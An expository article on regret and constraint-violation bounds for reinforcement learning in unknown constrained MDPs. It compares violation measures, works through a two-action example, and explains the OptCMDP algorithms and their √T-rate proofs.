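# Regret and Violation Bounds for Learning in Unknown Constrained Environments

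## The learning problem and its terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and observing the rewards they bring. Safe reinforcement learning also requires a second quantity, the cost, to stay below a threshold. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) motivates the subject with the example of a driver who wants to arrive without leaving the road, speeding or hitting another car. The standard mathematical model of safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. In the theory treated here, the learner starts without knowing how the environment behaves or what rewards and costs its actions bring. The theory concerns how much reward the learner must lose before it acts well, and how far it will exceed the threshold in the meantime. The learner risks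 exceeding the threshold because the most direct way to find out that an action's cost is too high is to take that action.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The learner plays T episodes of H steps each. At every step the environment is in one of S states, and the learner picks one of A actions. Taking action a in state s at step h brings an expected reward r(h,s,a) and an expected cost c(h,s,a), both between 0 and 1, and moves the environment to state s′ with probability p(s′ | h,s,a). Every episode starts from the same state. A policy π is a rule that fixes, for each step and state, the probability of each action. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of an episode under π and C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then:

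maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ b.

The threshold b lies between 0 and H, since no episode can cost more than H and a higher threshold would forbid nothing. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own threshold. The constraint applies to the expected cost, so a policy that satisfies it may still exceed b in individual episodes.

We can check the theory by hand on a very small example with one state, one step and b = 0.5. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0.25, and the risky action has reward 1 and cost 0.75. These figures are averages. For example, the risky action might incur a cost of 1 with probability 0.75 and no cost otherwise. A policy is the probability x of taking the risky action, so R = x and C = 0.25 + 0.5x.

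| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Slack (b minus cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe (x = 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Risky 40% of the time | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Risky half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always risky (x = 1) | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The best policy that respects the limit plays each action half the time and earns 0.5.

### Occupancy measures, and why the best policy may randomise

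In longer problems the policy itself is an awkward thing to optimise over, because the chance of reaching a late state is a product of many earlier choices. The occupancy measure removes the difficulty. For a policy π, let q(h,s,a) be the probability that at step h the environment is in state s and the learner takes action a. The expected total reward is the sum of the expected rewards at each step, and the expected reward at step h is the average of r(h,s,a) with the q(h,s,a) as weights. The same holds for cost, so

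R(π) = Σ q(h,s,a) · r(h,s,a) and C(π) = Σ q(h,s,a) · c(h,s,a),

where both sums run over all steps, states and actions. Reward and cost are linear in q.

A table of numbers q is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when its entries are non-negative, its first step matches the starting state, and the probability of being in a state at step h equals the probability of arriving there from step h − 1. These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a convex set, and optimal planning in a known CMDP becomes a linear program. The policy recovered from q takes action a in state s at step h with probability q(h,s,a) divided by the sum of q(h,s,·). Convexity also lets the learner mix policies, which safe learning uses constantly. If the learner tosses a fair coin before the episode and follows one policy throughout on heads and another on tails, its expected reward and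 cost are the averages of the two policies' expected rewards and costs.

The best policy may have to randomise. If every policy is plotted as a point (expected cost, expected reward), the points fill a convex polygon whose corners are deterministic policies. Without a constraint, some corner is always best. A cost limit cuts off part of the polygon along a straight line, and the best remaining point can lie partway along an edge, where only a mixture of two deterministic policies can reach it. In the two-action example, the polygon is the segment from (0.25, 0) to (0.75, 1) and the cut falls at its midpoint, so the only deterministic policy within the limit earns no reward.

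In a constrained MDP (CMDP), the best action in one state can depend on how often the process starts in another, because both states draw on one budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory of CMDPs, gives an example with a left state and a right state. Moving right adds 1 to the reward but subtracts 1 from the constrained quantity, while being in the right state adds 1 to both. If the process starts on the left with probability 0.6, the best policy stays left one time in three; if it starts there with probability 0.8, the best policy stays left three times in four. Ordinary dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and picks the best action in each state regardless of how the process got there. This procedure can fail in a CMDP, and many of the field's methods exist to get around that problem.

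For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, with K constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states, provided every deterministic policy gives a chain with a single recurrent class. For one constraint, it also shows that a round-robin policy, which does not randomise, is optimal. The round-robin counterpart in the two-action example alternates safe and risky episodes. Its average cost is exactly 0.5, but in every second episode the learner runs a policy with an expected cost of 0.75. Whether that is acceptable depends on how one adds up violations across episodes.

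### What the learner knows and sees

The learner knows the states, the actions, H and b, but not the transition probabilities, the rewards or the costs. Before each episode, it chooses a policy based on earlier episodes. It then runs the policy and records the states it visited, the actions it took, and a noisy reward and cost for each. It gets no information about actions it did not take, a setting called bandit feedback, so playing the safe action repeatedly does not reveal the cost of the risky one.

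Some theoretical work assumes the learner has a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample for any state and action. An online learner must instead reach a state to learn about it, and the policy it follows to get there incurs costs. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) study the online case in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*. They assume that rewards and costs are known and only the transitions are unknown, a simplification they say is easy to remove.

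C(π) is an average over all the ways an episode might go, so even complete data on one episode do not reveal it. The learner can only infer whether a policy was within the limit, and needs a measure of how wrong that inference may be.

### Confidence sets, optimism and pessimism

That measure comes from counting visits. Suppose the learner has taken action a in state s at step h a total of n times. Its estimate of the cost is the average of the n observed costs, and the error shrinks like 1/√n. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, use the radius √(ln(HSAT/δ)/n) around the estimate, where δ is the learner's tolerated failure probability. For the two-action example with T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.36 after 100 plays, 0.11 after 1,000 and 0.036 after 10,000. The risky action exceeds the limit by 0.25.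 Since the estimate may be off by a full radius, the learner needs a radius below 0.125 to be guaranteed to detect this, which takes 826 plays. For transitions, the learner keeps a set of probability tables compatible with the counts, again with widths of order 1/√n.

Optimism means planning with the most favourable values inside these sets, which are the estimated reward plus the radius and the estimated cost minus the radius. Efroni and colleagues require that the truly best policy always stays in the set of policies that look permissible, and that no policy looks worse than it is. The highest optimistic value is then at least as high as the true optimum, and the policy that has it can fall short of that value only because of errors in the estimates for the states and actions it visits. Visiting them shrinks those errors, but the learner can exceed the cost limit in the meantime. After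 100 plays with an average cost of 0.75, the risky action has an optimistic cost of 0.39, so the optimistic learner plays it in every episode and exceeds the limit by 0.25 each time. With the average unchanged, it would keep doing so until it had played the action 207 times, when the radius drops below 0.25.

Pessimism uses the least favourable values instead, and for safety it is applied to the cost. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) adds a margin of 1 + HS confidence radii to every estimated cost, where the HS term covers errors in the estimated transitions, and admits only policies whose inflated cost is at most b. If the true costs and transitions lie inside the confidence sets, every admitted policy is safe. The method is optimistic about the reward, so the learner still has a reason to explore. Its weakness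 is that at the start, with no data, every action has the highest possible pessimistic cost, so no policy qualifies.

All of this holds "with high probability", meaning that the confidence sets contain the truth for all states, actions, steps and episodes at once, except on an event whose probability is at most δ (or a small multiple of it). Outside that event, all the guarantees hold for the whole run. Safety in every episode with probability 0.95 is therefore a much stronger claim than safety in each episode separately with probability 0.95, which would allow hundreds of unsafe episodes in 10,000. Covering everything at once widens the intervals only through the logarithm in the radius. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 widens the intervals in the example by about 16 per cent. Nothing is guaranteed if the exceptional event occurs, and even otherwise only expected costs are guaranteed to be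 within the limit, so the best policy in the example will still produce an expensive episode about half the time.

### Regret

To measure lost reward, let π⋆ be the best policy that satisfies the constraint and πₜ the policy played in episode t. The regret over T episodes is

Regret(T) = Σₜ (R(π⋆) − R(πₜ)).

Always playing safe in the example gives a regret of 0.5 per episode, or 5,000 after 10,000 episodes. Always playing risky gives a regret of −5,000, because a policy that ignores the limit can earn more than the best policy that keeps to it. A regret bound for a constrained problem is therefore of little use without a bound on violations. Efroni and colleagues also use a stricter version of regret that counts only the episodes in which the learner earned less than π⋆, so that gains from unsafe episodes cannot offset losses in others.

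### Two margins: ρ and d

How quickly a learner can explore safely depends on how much room there is under the limit. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) defines two quantities that describe this room. The Slater margin ρ is the largest slack that any policy can achieve, measured on the tightest constraint if there are several. It is a property of the environment that the learner does not know. In the example, the always-safe policy achieves the largest slack, so ρ = 0.25.

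To satisfy the constraint from the first episode, the learner needs a baseline policy that it is given in advance and knows to be safe, along with an upper bound on that policy's expected cost. The baseline margin d is b minus this upper bound. No policy has more slack than ρ, so d cannot exceed ρ, but it can be far smaller for two reasons. The baseline's cost may be close to the limit. For example, an existing controller that plays the risky action 40 per cent of the time earns 0.4 and leaves d = 0.05. Alternatively, the baseline may be very safe, but the learner may have only a loose bound on its cost.

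A small d, as under the loose bound, slows learning. Suppose the baseline is the safe action and the learner knows nothing about the risky one, whose cost might be as high as 1. If it knows that the baseline costs 0.25, it may play the risky action with probability 1/3, because 2/3 · 0.25 + 1/3 · 1 = 0.5. If it knows only that the baseline costs at most 0.45, the same arithmetic permits a probability of 1/11. At these rates, the 826 risky plays it needs take about 2,500 episodes in the first case and 9,100 in the second, although the environment is identical and ρ is 0.25 in both. Bounds for safe learning carry factors of 1/d or 1/ρ, and which one appears can determine whether a bound is useful.

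### Why √T is the benchmark

If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner's average loss per episode does not shrink. If it grows like √T, the average loss shrinks toward zero as 1/√T. Ignoring constants, it is 0.01 after 10,000 episodes and 0.001 after a million.

No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √T in the worst case, even with no constraint. To tell apart two policies whose rewards differ by ε, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε² episodes. If the difference is about 1/√T, T episodes are barely enough, and a learner that keeps choosing the worse policy loses about 1/√T in each, or √T in total. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) uses a family of hard environments to prove that worst-case regret must be at least of order √(H³SAT) when transitions may differ from step to step. In these environments, the learner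 has to leave a waiting state at the right moment, walk down a tree of states to the right leaf, and take the right action there. One of the roughly HSA combinations of moment, leaf and action slightly raises the chance of reaching a state that gives reward for the rest of the episode. Several algorithms for the unconstrained problem attain the √(H³SAT) rate up to logarithmic factors.

The lower bound also applies to CMDPs, as Yu and colleagues point out, because the costs can be chosen so low that the constraint never binds. A constrained learner with regret of order √T therefore has the best possible dependence on the number of episodes. The added difficulty of the constraint appears in the factors that multiply √T, the terms added to it, and the violations during learning.

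## What counts as a constraint violation

A bound on how far a learner exceeds the limit depends on how one adds up the excess. Definitions differ on whether an episode under the limit can offset one over it, and on whether the cost is a policy's average, a single step's average, or what the learner actually incurs.

### Signed and positive sums

Write [x]₊ for the larger of x and 0. Most of the literature uses one of two totals:

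Signed violation: V(T) = Σₜ (C(πₜ) − b)

Positive violation: V₊(T) = Σₜ [C(πₜ) − b]₊

With several constraints, the violation is the largest of the sums computed for each constraint. In the signed sum, a very safe episode cancels an unsafe one, which Efroni and colleagues call error cancellation. In the positive sum, a safe episode contributes 0. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) explains that the learner therefore cannot recover from large early violations by playing very safe policies later.

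Since x is never larger than [x]₊, a bound on positive violation is also a bound on signed violation, but the reverse is not true. If the alternating learner from the two-action example runs for 1,000 episodes, starting with the safe action, its expected cost is 0.25 below the limit in 500 episodes and 0.25 above it in the other 500. Its signed violation is therefore 0, but its positive violation is 125, and half of its episodes are unsafe however long it continues. Its reward alternates between 0 and 1 while the best permitted policy earns 0.5, so its signed regret is also 0. Counting only the episodes in which it earned less than 0.5, its regret is 250.

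Checking the signed sum more often does not help, because this learner's signed violation is either −0.25 or 0 after any number of episodes. The learner would therefore satisfy even the guarantee that Efroni and colleagues prove for their dual methods, which bounds the signed sum at every point of the run.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that driving carefully in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in an earlier one. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the examples of power grids, where repeated violations cause mechanical or thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe violations may do irreversible harm. The problem arises in practice because primal-dual learners, which adjust a penalty on cost after each episode,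 tend to alternate between exceeding the limit and staying below it.

### What a positive bound guarantees

A bound on positive violation limits the number of clearly unsafe episodes. If V₊(T) is at most B, then at most B/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more, since each adds at least ε to the sum. For example, if B = 100 after 10,000 episodes, which is the √T rate without its constants, at most 400 episodes, or 4 per cent, can exceed the limit by 0.25 or more, as the risky action does. A bound that grows faster with T may not rule anything out. Müller and colleagues prove a bound of order T^(13/14) for their algorithm, and even without constants this rules out nothing at ε = 0.25 until T passes 4¹⁴, about 270 million episodes.

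The count leaves out small excesses. A learner that exceeds the limit by 0.0001 in each of 10,000 episodes has a positive violation of 1 and no safe episodes. Müller and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to run the algorithm with a slightly stricter limit, b − ε. Any episode that breaks the real limit then exceeds the stricter one by more than ε, so a count against the stricter limit includes every unsafe episode. At the √T rate, with ε = 0.1, at most 1,000 of 10,000 episodes are unsafe. The stricter limit also lowers the reward. In the two-action example, the best policy under a limit of 0.4 takes the risky action 30 per cent of the time and earns 0.3 per episode instead of 0.5, which is 2,000 less over the run.

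Zero violation requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, C(πₜ) ≤ b in all T episodes simultaneously. This is equivalent to V₊(T) = 0 with the same probability, so it implies both of the other bounds. Müller and colleagues observe that achieving it in an unknown CMDP requires a further assumption. Knowing a safe baseline policy is one such assumption.

A positive violation that hardly grows with T is a weaker guarantee, and the constant matters. Zuo, Wang and He prove such a bound without a known safe policy, but their proof allows the maximum violation H in every episode of an initial phase. The bound on that phase's length contains a factor of H⁹, which is already about two million for H = 5.

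### The coin-toss policy

Positive violation also has a weakness, because it can be zero for a learner that often takes the risky action. A learner that tosses a fair coin in every episode and takes the risky action on heads has an expected cost of 0.5 each time, so its violation is zero in every episode. Its regret is also zero, because this is the best permitted policy. Yet over 1,000 episodes it takes the risky action about 500 times (between 469 and 531 times in 95 per cent of runs), about as often as the alternating learner, which has a violation of 125.

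Part of the difference comes from how violation is calculated. C(πₜ) averages over randomness inside the policy, but not over choices the learner makes before it settles on a policy. Suppose the learner tosses the coin first and then commits to "always risky" or "always safe" for the episode. Its actions have the same distribution as before, but its expected positive violation over 1,000 episodes is now 125.

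Tossing a coin and alternating still differ. If each episode is the treatment of a different patient, the coin gives every patient an expected cost of 0.5, whereas alternating gives every second patient an expected cost of 0.75. Positive violation measures the risk of each episode in advance, and by that standard the coin-toss policy is fair to everyone. About half of the patients still receive the risky treatment. An expected-cost constraint with b = 0.5 permits this, and a better algorithm would not prevent it, because the optimal policy does the same.

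For some costs, savings in one episode can offset overspending in another. If the learner pays for energy or materials out of one account, spending 0.75 in one episode and 0.25 in the next leaves the same balance as spending 0.5 twice. A budget on expected cost is then appropriate, and the signed sum may be the right way to total the violations. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) accept in *Safety by Design* that controlling the average cost is enough in some applications. But the argument holds only if the balance carries over without further harm, which is not always true even of money. Müller and colleagues describe an investor who goes into debt whenever an investment exceeds the budget, and whose risk grows with the debt. For that investor, as for a patient, savings in one round do not undo an excess in another.

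### Limits on single steps

A step-wise constraint removes the averaging over the learner's own choices. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, add up the excess at each state s(t,h) and action a(t,h) that the learner actually visits at step h of episode t:

Step-wise violation: Σₜ Σₕ [c(h, s(t,h), a(t,h)) − b′]₊

Here b′ is a limit on the expected cost of one step, and a low-cost step does not offset a high-cost one. With b′ = 0.5 in the two-action example, each risky action adds 0.25 to the violation, whether the learner chose it by a coin flip or by a schedule. The table gives the totals for four learners over 1,000 episodes, with regret measured against the best policy under the expected-cost limit.

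| Learner | Signed violation | Positive violation | Step-wise violation | Signed regret | Positive regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −250 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Alternating | 0 | 125 | 125 | 0 | 250 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | about 125 | 0 | 0 |
| Always risky | 250 | 250 | 250 | −500 | 0 |

When b = H·b′, a step-wise bound is stronger than an episode bound. The per-step excesses add up to at least the excess of the episode total, so a policy's expected step-wise violation is at least [C(π) − b]₊. A bound on the episode violation does not bound the step-wise violation, as the coin-toss policy shows. This can happen without randomness too. With H = 2, b = 1 and b′ = 0.5, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at the first step and 0 at the second meets the episode limit exactly but has a step-wise violation of 0.5 in every episode. If b is smaller than H·b′, a policy can also satisfy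 every step-wise limit and still break the episode limit.

The stricter, step-wise limit changes the policy that regret is measured against. In the example, the best policy permitted under this limit always plays safe and earns nothing, so the learner that always plays safe has a regret of 0 instead of 500. A smaller regret under a step-wise limit therefore need not mean more reward.

### Limits on realised cost

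The step-wise sum still uses the expected cost of each action. An action with a low average may occasionally be very expensive, and Dragazis and Pacchiano argue that this matters most when the choice of action also affects how variable the outcome is, as with a drug dose or a vehicle's speed. They study contextual bandits, which are one-step problems in which the learner sees some information about the situation before it acts. If Cₜ is the cost that the learner actually pays in round t, they require

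P(Cₜ ≤ b) ≥ 1 − η in every round,

where η is the share of expensive outcomes that the user tolerates (they write δ).

Neither this constraint nor the expected-cost constraint implies the other. If the observed costs in the two-action example are always 0 or 1, the coin-toss policy meets the expected-cost limit but incurs a cost of 1 in half of its episodes. No policy that meets the limit can do so more often, because by Markov's inequality a policy with an expected cost of at most b can incur a cost of 2b or more at most half the time. Conversely, an action that costs 0.5 with probability 0.95 and 1 otherwise satisfies the realised-cost constraint with η = 0.05, but its expected cost is 0.525, which exceeds the limit.

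The realised-cost constraint also depends on the distribution of costs, not only their averages. If observed costs are 0 or 1, the safe action costs 1 a quarter of the time, so no policy in the example satisfies the constraint for η below 0.25. If the safe action instead always costs 0.25 and the risky one 0.75, a policy satisfies the constraint as long as it plays the risky action with probability at most η.

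In the model of Dragazis and Pacchiano, the learner picks a dose, and a known increasing function g of the dose, with values from 0 to 1, multiplies both the average cost m and the noise around it. Their learner does not know how the noise is distributed, only a bound κ on its scale. They show that a dose satisfies the realised-cost constraint if

g · (m + κ√(2 ln(1/η))) ≤ b.

Suppose m = 0.3, κ = 0.2, b = 0.5 and η = 0.05. The expected-cost limit allows the full dose, g = 1, because m is below b. The realised-cost condition allows only g ≤ 0.63. In simulations with ten different thresholds, the algorithm that limits realised cost exceeded the limit in 0.02 per cent of rounds, against 13 to 24 per cent for an algorithm that limits only expected cost. This shows how much the choice of constraint matters, but the authors acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the second algorithm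 was not designed to limit realised costs. The guarantee also holds for each round separately, so with η = 0.05 it permits about 50 rounds in 1,000 to exceed the limit.

### Why regret may need positive parts too

Rewards can cancel just as violations can. Suppose a learner takes the risky action for 500 episodes and then the safe one for 500. Its signed regret is 0, although it ends up with a policy that earns nothing. The stricter regret of Efroni and colleagues sums only the positive parts,

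Regret₊(T) = Σₜ [R(π⋆) − R(πₜ)]₊,

which is 250 for this learner.

Müller and colleagues defend counting only the positive part of each episode's regret with the case of an operator who pays out no more than a permitted policy could have earned. Surplus reward from unsafe episodes is then worthless, so the loss per episode is exactly the positive part. They also see a case for signed regret, since someone who wants to maximise wealth may be glad to keep the surplus. On that view, one would sum positive parts only for violations.

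The choice matters less once positive violation is small, as a short argument shows. Take an unsafe policy π that exceeds the limit by v, and let σ be the policy with the largest slack, ρ. A learner that plays π with probability ρ/(ρ + v) and σ otherwise has an expected cost of exactly b, so it cannot earn more than π⋆. Rearranging this gives

R(π) − R(π⋆) ≤ (v/ρ) · (R(π⋆) − R(σ)).

In the example, each unit of excess cost therefore brings at most 0.5/0.25 = 2 units of extra reward. Summed over episodes, this means Regret₊(T) is at most the signed regret plus 2V₊(T). The alternating learner attains this bound, since 250 = 0 + 2 · 125. In general the factor is at most H/ρ, so signed regret and positive violation together bound positive regret, though the bound gets looser as the Slater margin ρ shrinks. Signed regret and signed violation are not enough to bound it, since both are 0 for the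 alternating learner while its positive regret is 250.

### The last policy and a random past policy

A user who wants a single policy after learning can use a mixture that draws one of the T played policies uniformly at random before each episode. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so the mixture has expected cost b + V(T)/T and expected reward R(π⋆) − Regret(T)/T. Signed bounds on regret and violation are enough to control both. With the alternating learner's history, the mixture is the coin-toss policy, which is optimal.

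If the user instead draws once and keeps the result, there is an even chance that it is the risky policy, which has an expected cost of 0.75 in every later episode. A bound on positive violation limits this danger, because the probability of drawing a policy that exceeds the limit by ε or more is at most V₊(T)/(εT). With V₊(T) = 100, T = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, that probability is at most 4 per cent.

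Neither kind of sum guarantees anything about the last policy. Suppose a learner plays the optimal policy except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it takes the risky action. After 10,000 episodes its positive violation is only 25 and its positive regret is 0, but episode 10,000 is one of the risky ones. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) notes that regret growing more slowly than T does not ensure convergence to an optimal policy. It proves a uniform-PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee instead. With high probability, and for every ε at once, the number of episodes with an error above ε stays below a fixed polynomial in 1/ε, however long the run. The learner above fails this test because it never stops making errors of 0.25.

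Last-iterate convergence requires the reward shortfall and the excess cost of πₜ to go to zero as t grows. It implies that V₊(T)/T and Regret₊(T)/T also go to zero, because the average of a vanishing sequence vanishes. Zuo, Wang and He argue that a guarantee for the average policy alone may hide risks in the final one. Of the six algorithms with bounds on positive sums that they compare, the three with regret of order √T have no guarantee for the last policy, and the three that have one have regret bounds of order T^(5/6) or worse.

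## Optimistic planning with occupancy measures

Efroni et al. (2020) prove that the OptCMDP algorithm keeps both positive regret and positive violation of order √T, even when the learner has no safe policy to start from and the constraint leaves no slack. Before each episode, the learner solves a linear program over occupancy measures to find the best policy for the most favourable environment consistent with its data, and then plays that policy.

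### The program for a known environment

If the learner knew the transitions, rewards and costs, its only unknowns would be the HSA numbers q(h,s,a), and each kind of cost would add one inequality. The transition probabilities enter the program only through the arrival condition. For every state s and every step h after the first, it requires

Σ q(h,s,·) = Σ p(s | h−1,s′,a′) · q(h−1,s′,a′),

where the sum on the right runs over all s′ and a′.

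### Searching over transitions as well

The learner can use optimistic values for unknown rewards and costs, since a higher reward or a lower cost makes every policy look better. Transitions have no such best value, because a higher chance of reaching some state may raise both the reward and the cost. The learner therefore has to search over the plausible transitions and the policy together. The arrival condition then contains products of two unknowns, p and q, so the program is no longer linear.

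A change of variables repairs this. Let z(h,s,a,s′) be the probability that at step h the learner is in s, takes a and moves to s′, which equals q(h,s,a) · p(s′ | h,s,a). The arrival condition now requires that the sum of z(h,s,·,·) equal the sum of z(h−1,·,·,s), with no p in it. To keep the transitions plausible, the learner adds, for every h, s, a and s′,

(p̂ − β) · Σ z(h,s,a,·) ≤ z(h,s,a,s′) ≤ (p̂ + β) · Σ z(h,s,a,·),

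where p̂ is the observed frequency of the transition and β is its confidence width. Both are fixed numbers when the learner solves the program, so these conditions are linear too. For example, suppose action a has led to s′ in 30 per cent of past visits, with a width of 0.1. If a policy takes a in s at that step with probability 0.5, z(h,s,a,s′) may lie anywhere between 0.10 and 0.20.

The solution contains both a policy and an imagined environment:

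π(a | h,s) = Σ z(h,s,a,·) / Σ z(h,s,·,·) and p̃(s′ | h,s,a) = z(h,s,a,s′) / Σ z(h,s,a,·).

The learner plays π in the real environment, records what happens and solves a new program for the next episode.

The width β is roughly 2√(p̂(1 − p̂)L/n) + 5L/n, where n is the number of visits and L = ln(6HSAT/δ). It shrinks faster for transitions that almost always or almost never happen. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, β after 10,000 visits is about 0.054 if p̂ = 0.5 and about 0.018 if p̂ = 0.01.

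### Why the planned reward is never too low

When all the confidence sets contain the true values, the learner can choose the true transitions, and its optimistic costs are no higher than the true costs. The best permitted policy π⋆, paired with the true transitions, then has a planned cost of at most C(π⋆) ≤ b, so this pair is feasible for every program the learner solves. Its planned reward is at least the true reward R(π⋆). Since the learner maximizes planned reward, the planned reward R̃ₜ of the policy it chooses is also at least R(π⋆).

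Write C̃ₜ for the planned cost of that policy. The program guarantees C̃ₜ ≤ b. In each episode, then,

R(π⋆) − R(πₜ) ≤ R̃ₜ − R(πₜ) and C(πₜ) − b ≤ C(πₜ) − C̃ₜ.

Both right-hand sides measure the gap between the values the learner planned for its policy and the policy's true values. These gaps are estimation errors, so they shrink with better data.

These errors can be negative in the extended program, although Efroni and colleagues argue that they never are and that taking positive parts on the left therefore changes nothing. If the limit is slack, the learner may overestimate the chance of reaching a state with both high reward and high cost, and its planned cost then exceeds the true one. The result still holds because their summation lemma bounds the absolute values of the errors, and [C(πₜ) − b]₊ is at most |C(πₜ) − C̃ₜ|. The same holds for reward. Each episode's reward shortfall and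 cost excess are therefore bounded without relying on later episodes to offset them.

The argument also never divides by the slack under the limit, because it compares the learner only with π⋆, which need not have slack. If b in the two-action example were 0.25 instead of 0.5, always playing safe would be the only permitted policy and ρ would be 0. That policy's optimistic cost would still be at most 0.25, so the proof would hold unchanged. The dual algorithms in the same paper do need a policy with slack, and their bounds cover only signed sums.

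### Why the errors sum to order √T

For a fixed policy, the gap between planned and true cost is a sum over the steps of an episode. Each step contributes the error in that step's cost, plus the error in the transition probabilities multiplied by the planned cost of the remaining steps. These errors are averaged over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the real environment, and the learner then gains data about them.

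After n visits to a state-action pair, the cost error is of order 1/√n. The transition error matters more because it is multiplied by the planned cost of the remaining steps, which is at most of order H. If N is the largest number of states that any one action can lead to, the errors in the individual probabilities add up to about √(N/n), so the step contributes an error of about H√(N/n).

It remains to add up 1/√n. If the learner visits one combination of step, state and action M times, the terms 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√M come to at most 2√M. There are HSA combinations and HT visits in all, and the total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, which gives 2√(HSA · HT) = 2H√(SAT). (The policy fixes expected visits, not actual ones, so the proof also needs the actual count to be at least half the expected count, up to a logarithmic term. This holds with high probability.) Multiplying by H√N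 gives

Regret₊(T) and V₊(T) of order H²√(SNAT),

up to logarithms and a term of order (√N + H)H²SA that does not grow with T. Since N is at most S, the rate is at most H²S√(AT). The number of constraints enters only through a logarithm.

Efroni and colleagues state the bound without the factor A, although their lemma on visit counts contributes √A. The factor is necessary because, without it, the bound would fall below the √(H³SAT) lower bound of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues whenever A exceeded NH. The hard environments used to prove that lower bound need only two possible successors per action.

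### What the learner does in the two-action example

The example has no transitions, so only the costs need confidence intervals. Once the limit binds, the planned cost is exactly 0.5, and the true cost exceeds it by the average confidence radius of the actions played. After 1,000 plays of each action, with T = 10,000, the radius is 0.11. The learner plays the risky action with probability 0.73 instead of 0.5, so its true cost exceeds the limit by 0.11.

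We can work out the whole run if we assume that the rewards are known, the observed averages equal the true costs, and negative cost estimates count as zero. The learner takes the risky action for about the first 207 episodes, then mixes in the safe one increasingly often. Its total violation over 10,000 episodes is about 900, or 0.09 per episode, and the violation in the last episode is still about 0.05. Over a million episodes, the total is about 11,700, or 0.012 per episode. The total violation grows about 13-fold when the number of episodes grows 100-fold, which matches the √T rate with its logarithmic factor.

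This learner exceeds the limit in every episode because its optimistic estimates err in only one direction. Its positive regret is zero, since it always earns more than the best permitted policy. The method therefore suits problems where small, shrinking violations are tolerable. Pessimistic methods, such as those in Liu et al. (2021), tighten the limit instead, which introduces a factor of 1/d into the regret.

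### A bonus in place of the search

The extended program has HS²A unknowns, against HSA for a known environment. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, that is 20,000 instead of 1,000. A second algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, OptCMDP-bonus, returns to the smaller size. The learner plans with the observed frequencies p̂ as if they were the true transitions, and makes up for the error by subtracting from each cost a bonus of

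β_c + H · Σ β(s′),

where β_c is the radius for the cost and the sum runs over the widths of all transitions from that state and action. It adds the same bonus to the reward. Wrong transition probabilities can change the expected cost of the remaining steps by at most H times the sum of their errors, so the bonus covers the mistake. Here the planned cost of every policy really is at most its true cost, and the errors are never negative.

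The two algorithms compare as follows, up to constants and logarithms:

| | OptCMDP | OptCMDP-bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns in the program | HS²A | HSA |
| Term that grows with T | H²√(SNAT) | H²√(SNAT) |
| Term that does not grow with T | (√N + H)H²SA | S²H⁴A(NH + S) |
| Size of that term for S = N = 20, A = 5, H = 10 | about 145,000 | 4.4 billion |

No learner can lose more than HT, so a bound is informative only once it falls below HT. The fixed term determines when that happens. In the last row's environment, it takes roughly 230,000 episodes for the OptCMDP bound and about 450 million for the bonus version's bound. These figures come from the proofs, and the algorithms may do much better in practice.

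The fixed term is large because the bonus can push planned totals outside the range from 0 to H by up to about √S·H². In unconstrained problems, algorithms usually truncate planned values to this range during backward planning. But backward planning does not solve a CMDP, and nobody had found a way to express the truncation as a linear condition on q. Efroni and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm for the truncated problem exists.

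Both versions solve a new linear program in every episode. The authors expect this to take too much computation to be practical for large state spaces, so they turn to the dual algorithms.

### Better dependence on S and H

The rate H²S√(AT) exceeds the unconstrained lower bound √(H³SAT) by a factor of √(SH). With 20 states and 10 steps, that factor is about 14. Since regret per episode falls like 1/√T, the learner needs 200 times as many episodes to get the same guarantee as one that achieves the lower bound. The gap closed slowly, and *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025), which treats random thresholds, still has the 2020 rate √(SNH⁴T) as a leading term, alongside another that depends on a Slater margin.

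In their 2026 paper on sample complexity, Liu and colleagues explain why the sharper proofs for unconstrained problems do not carry over to CMDPs. One of these proofs requires the optimal policy to do at least as well as the learner's from every state and at every step. In a CMDP, π⋆ may forgo reward in one state to save its budget for another, so a learner that uses more of the budget there can do better than π⋆ from that point on.

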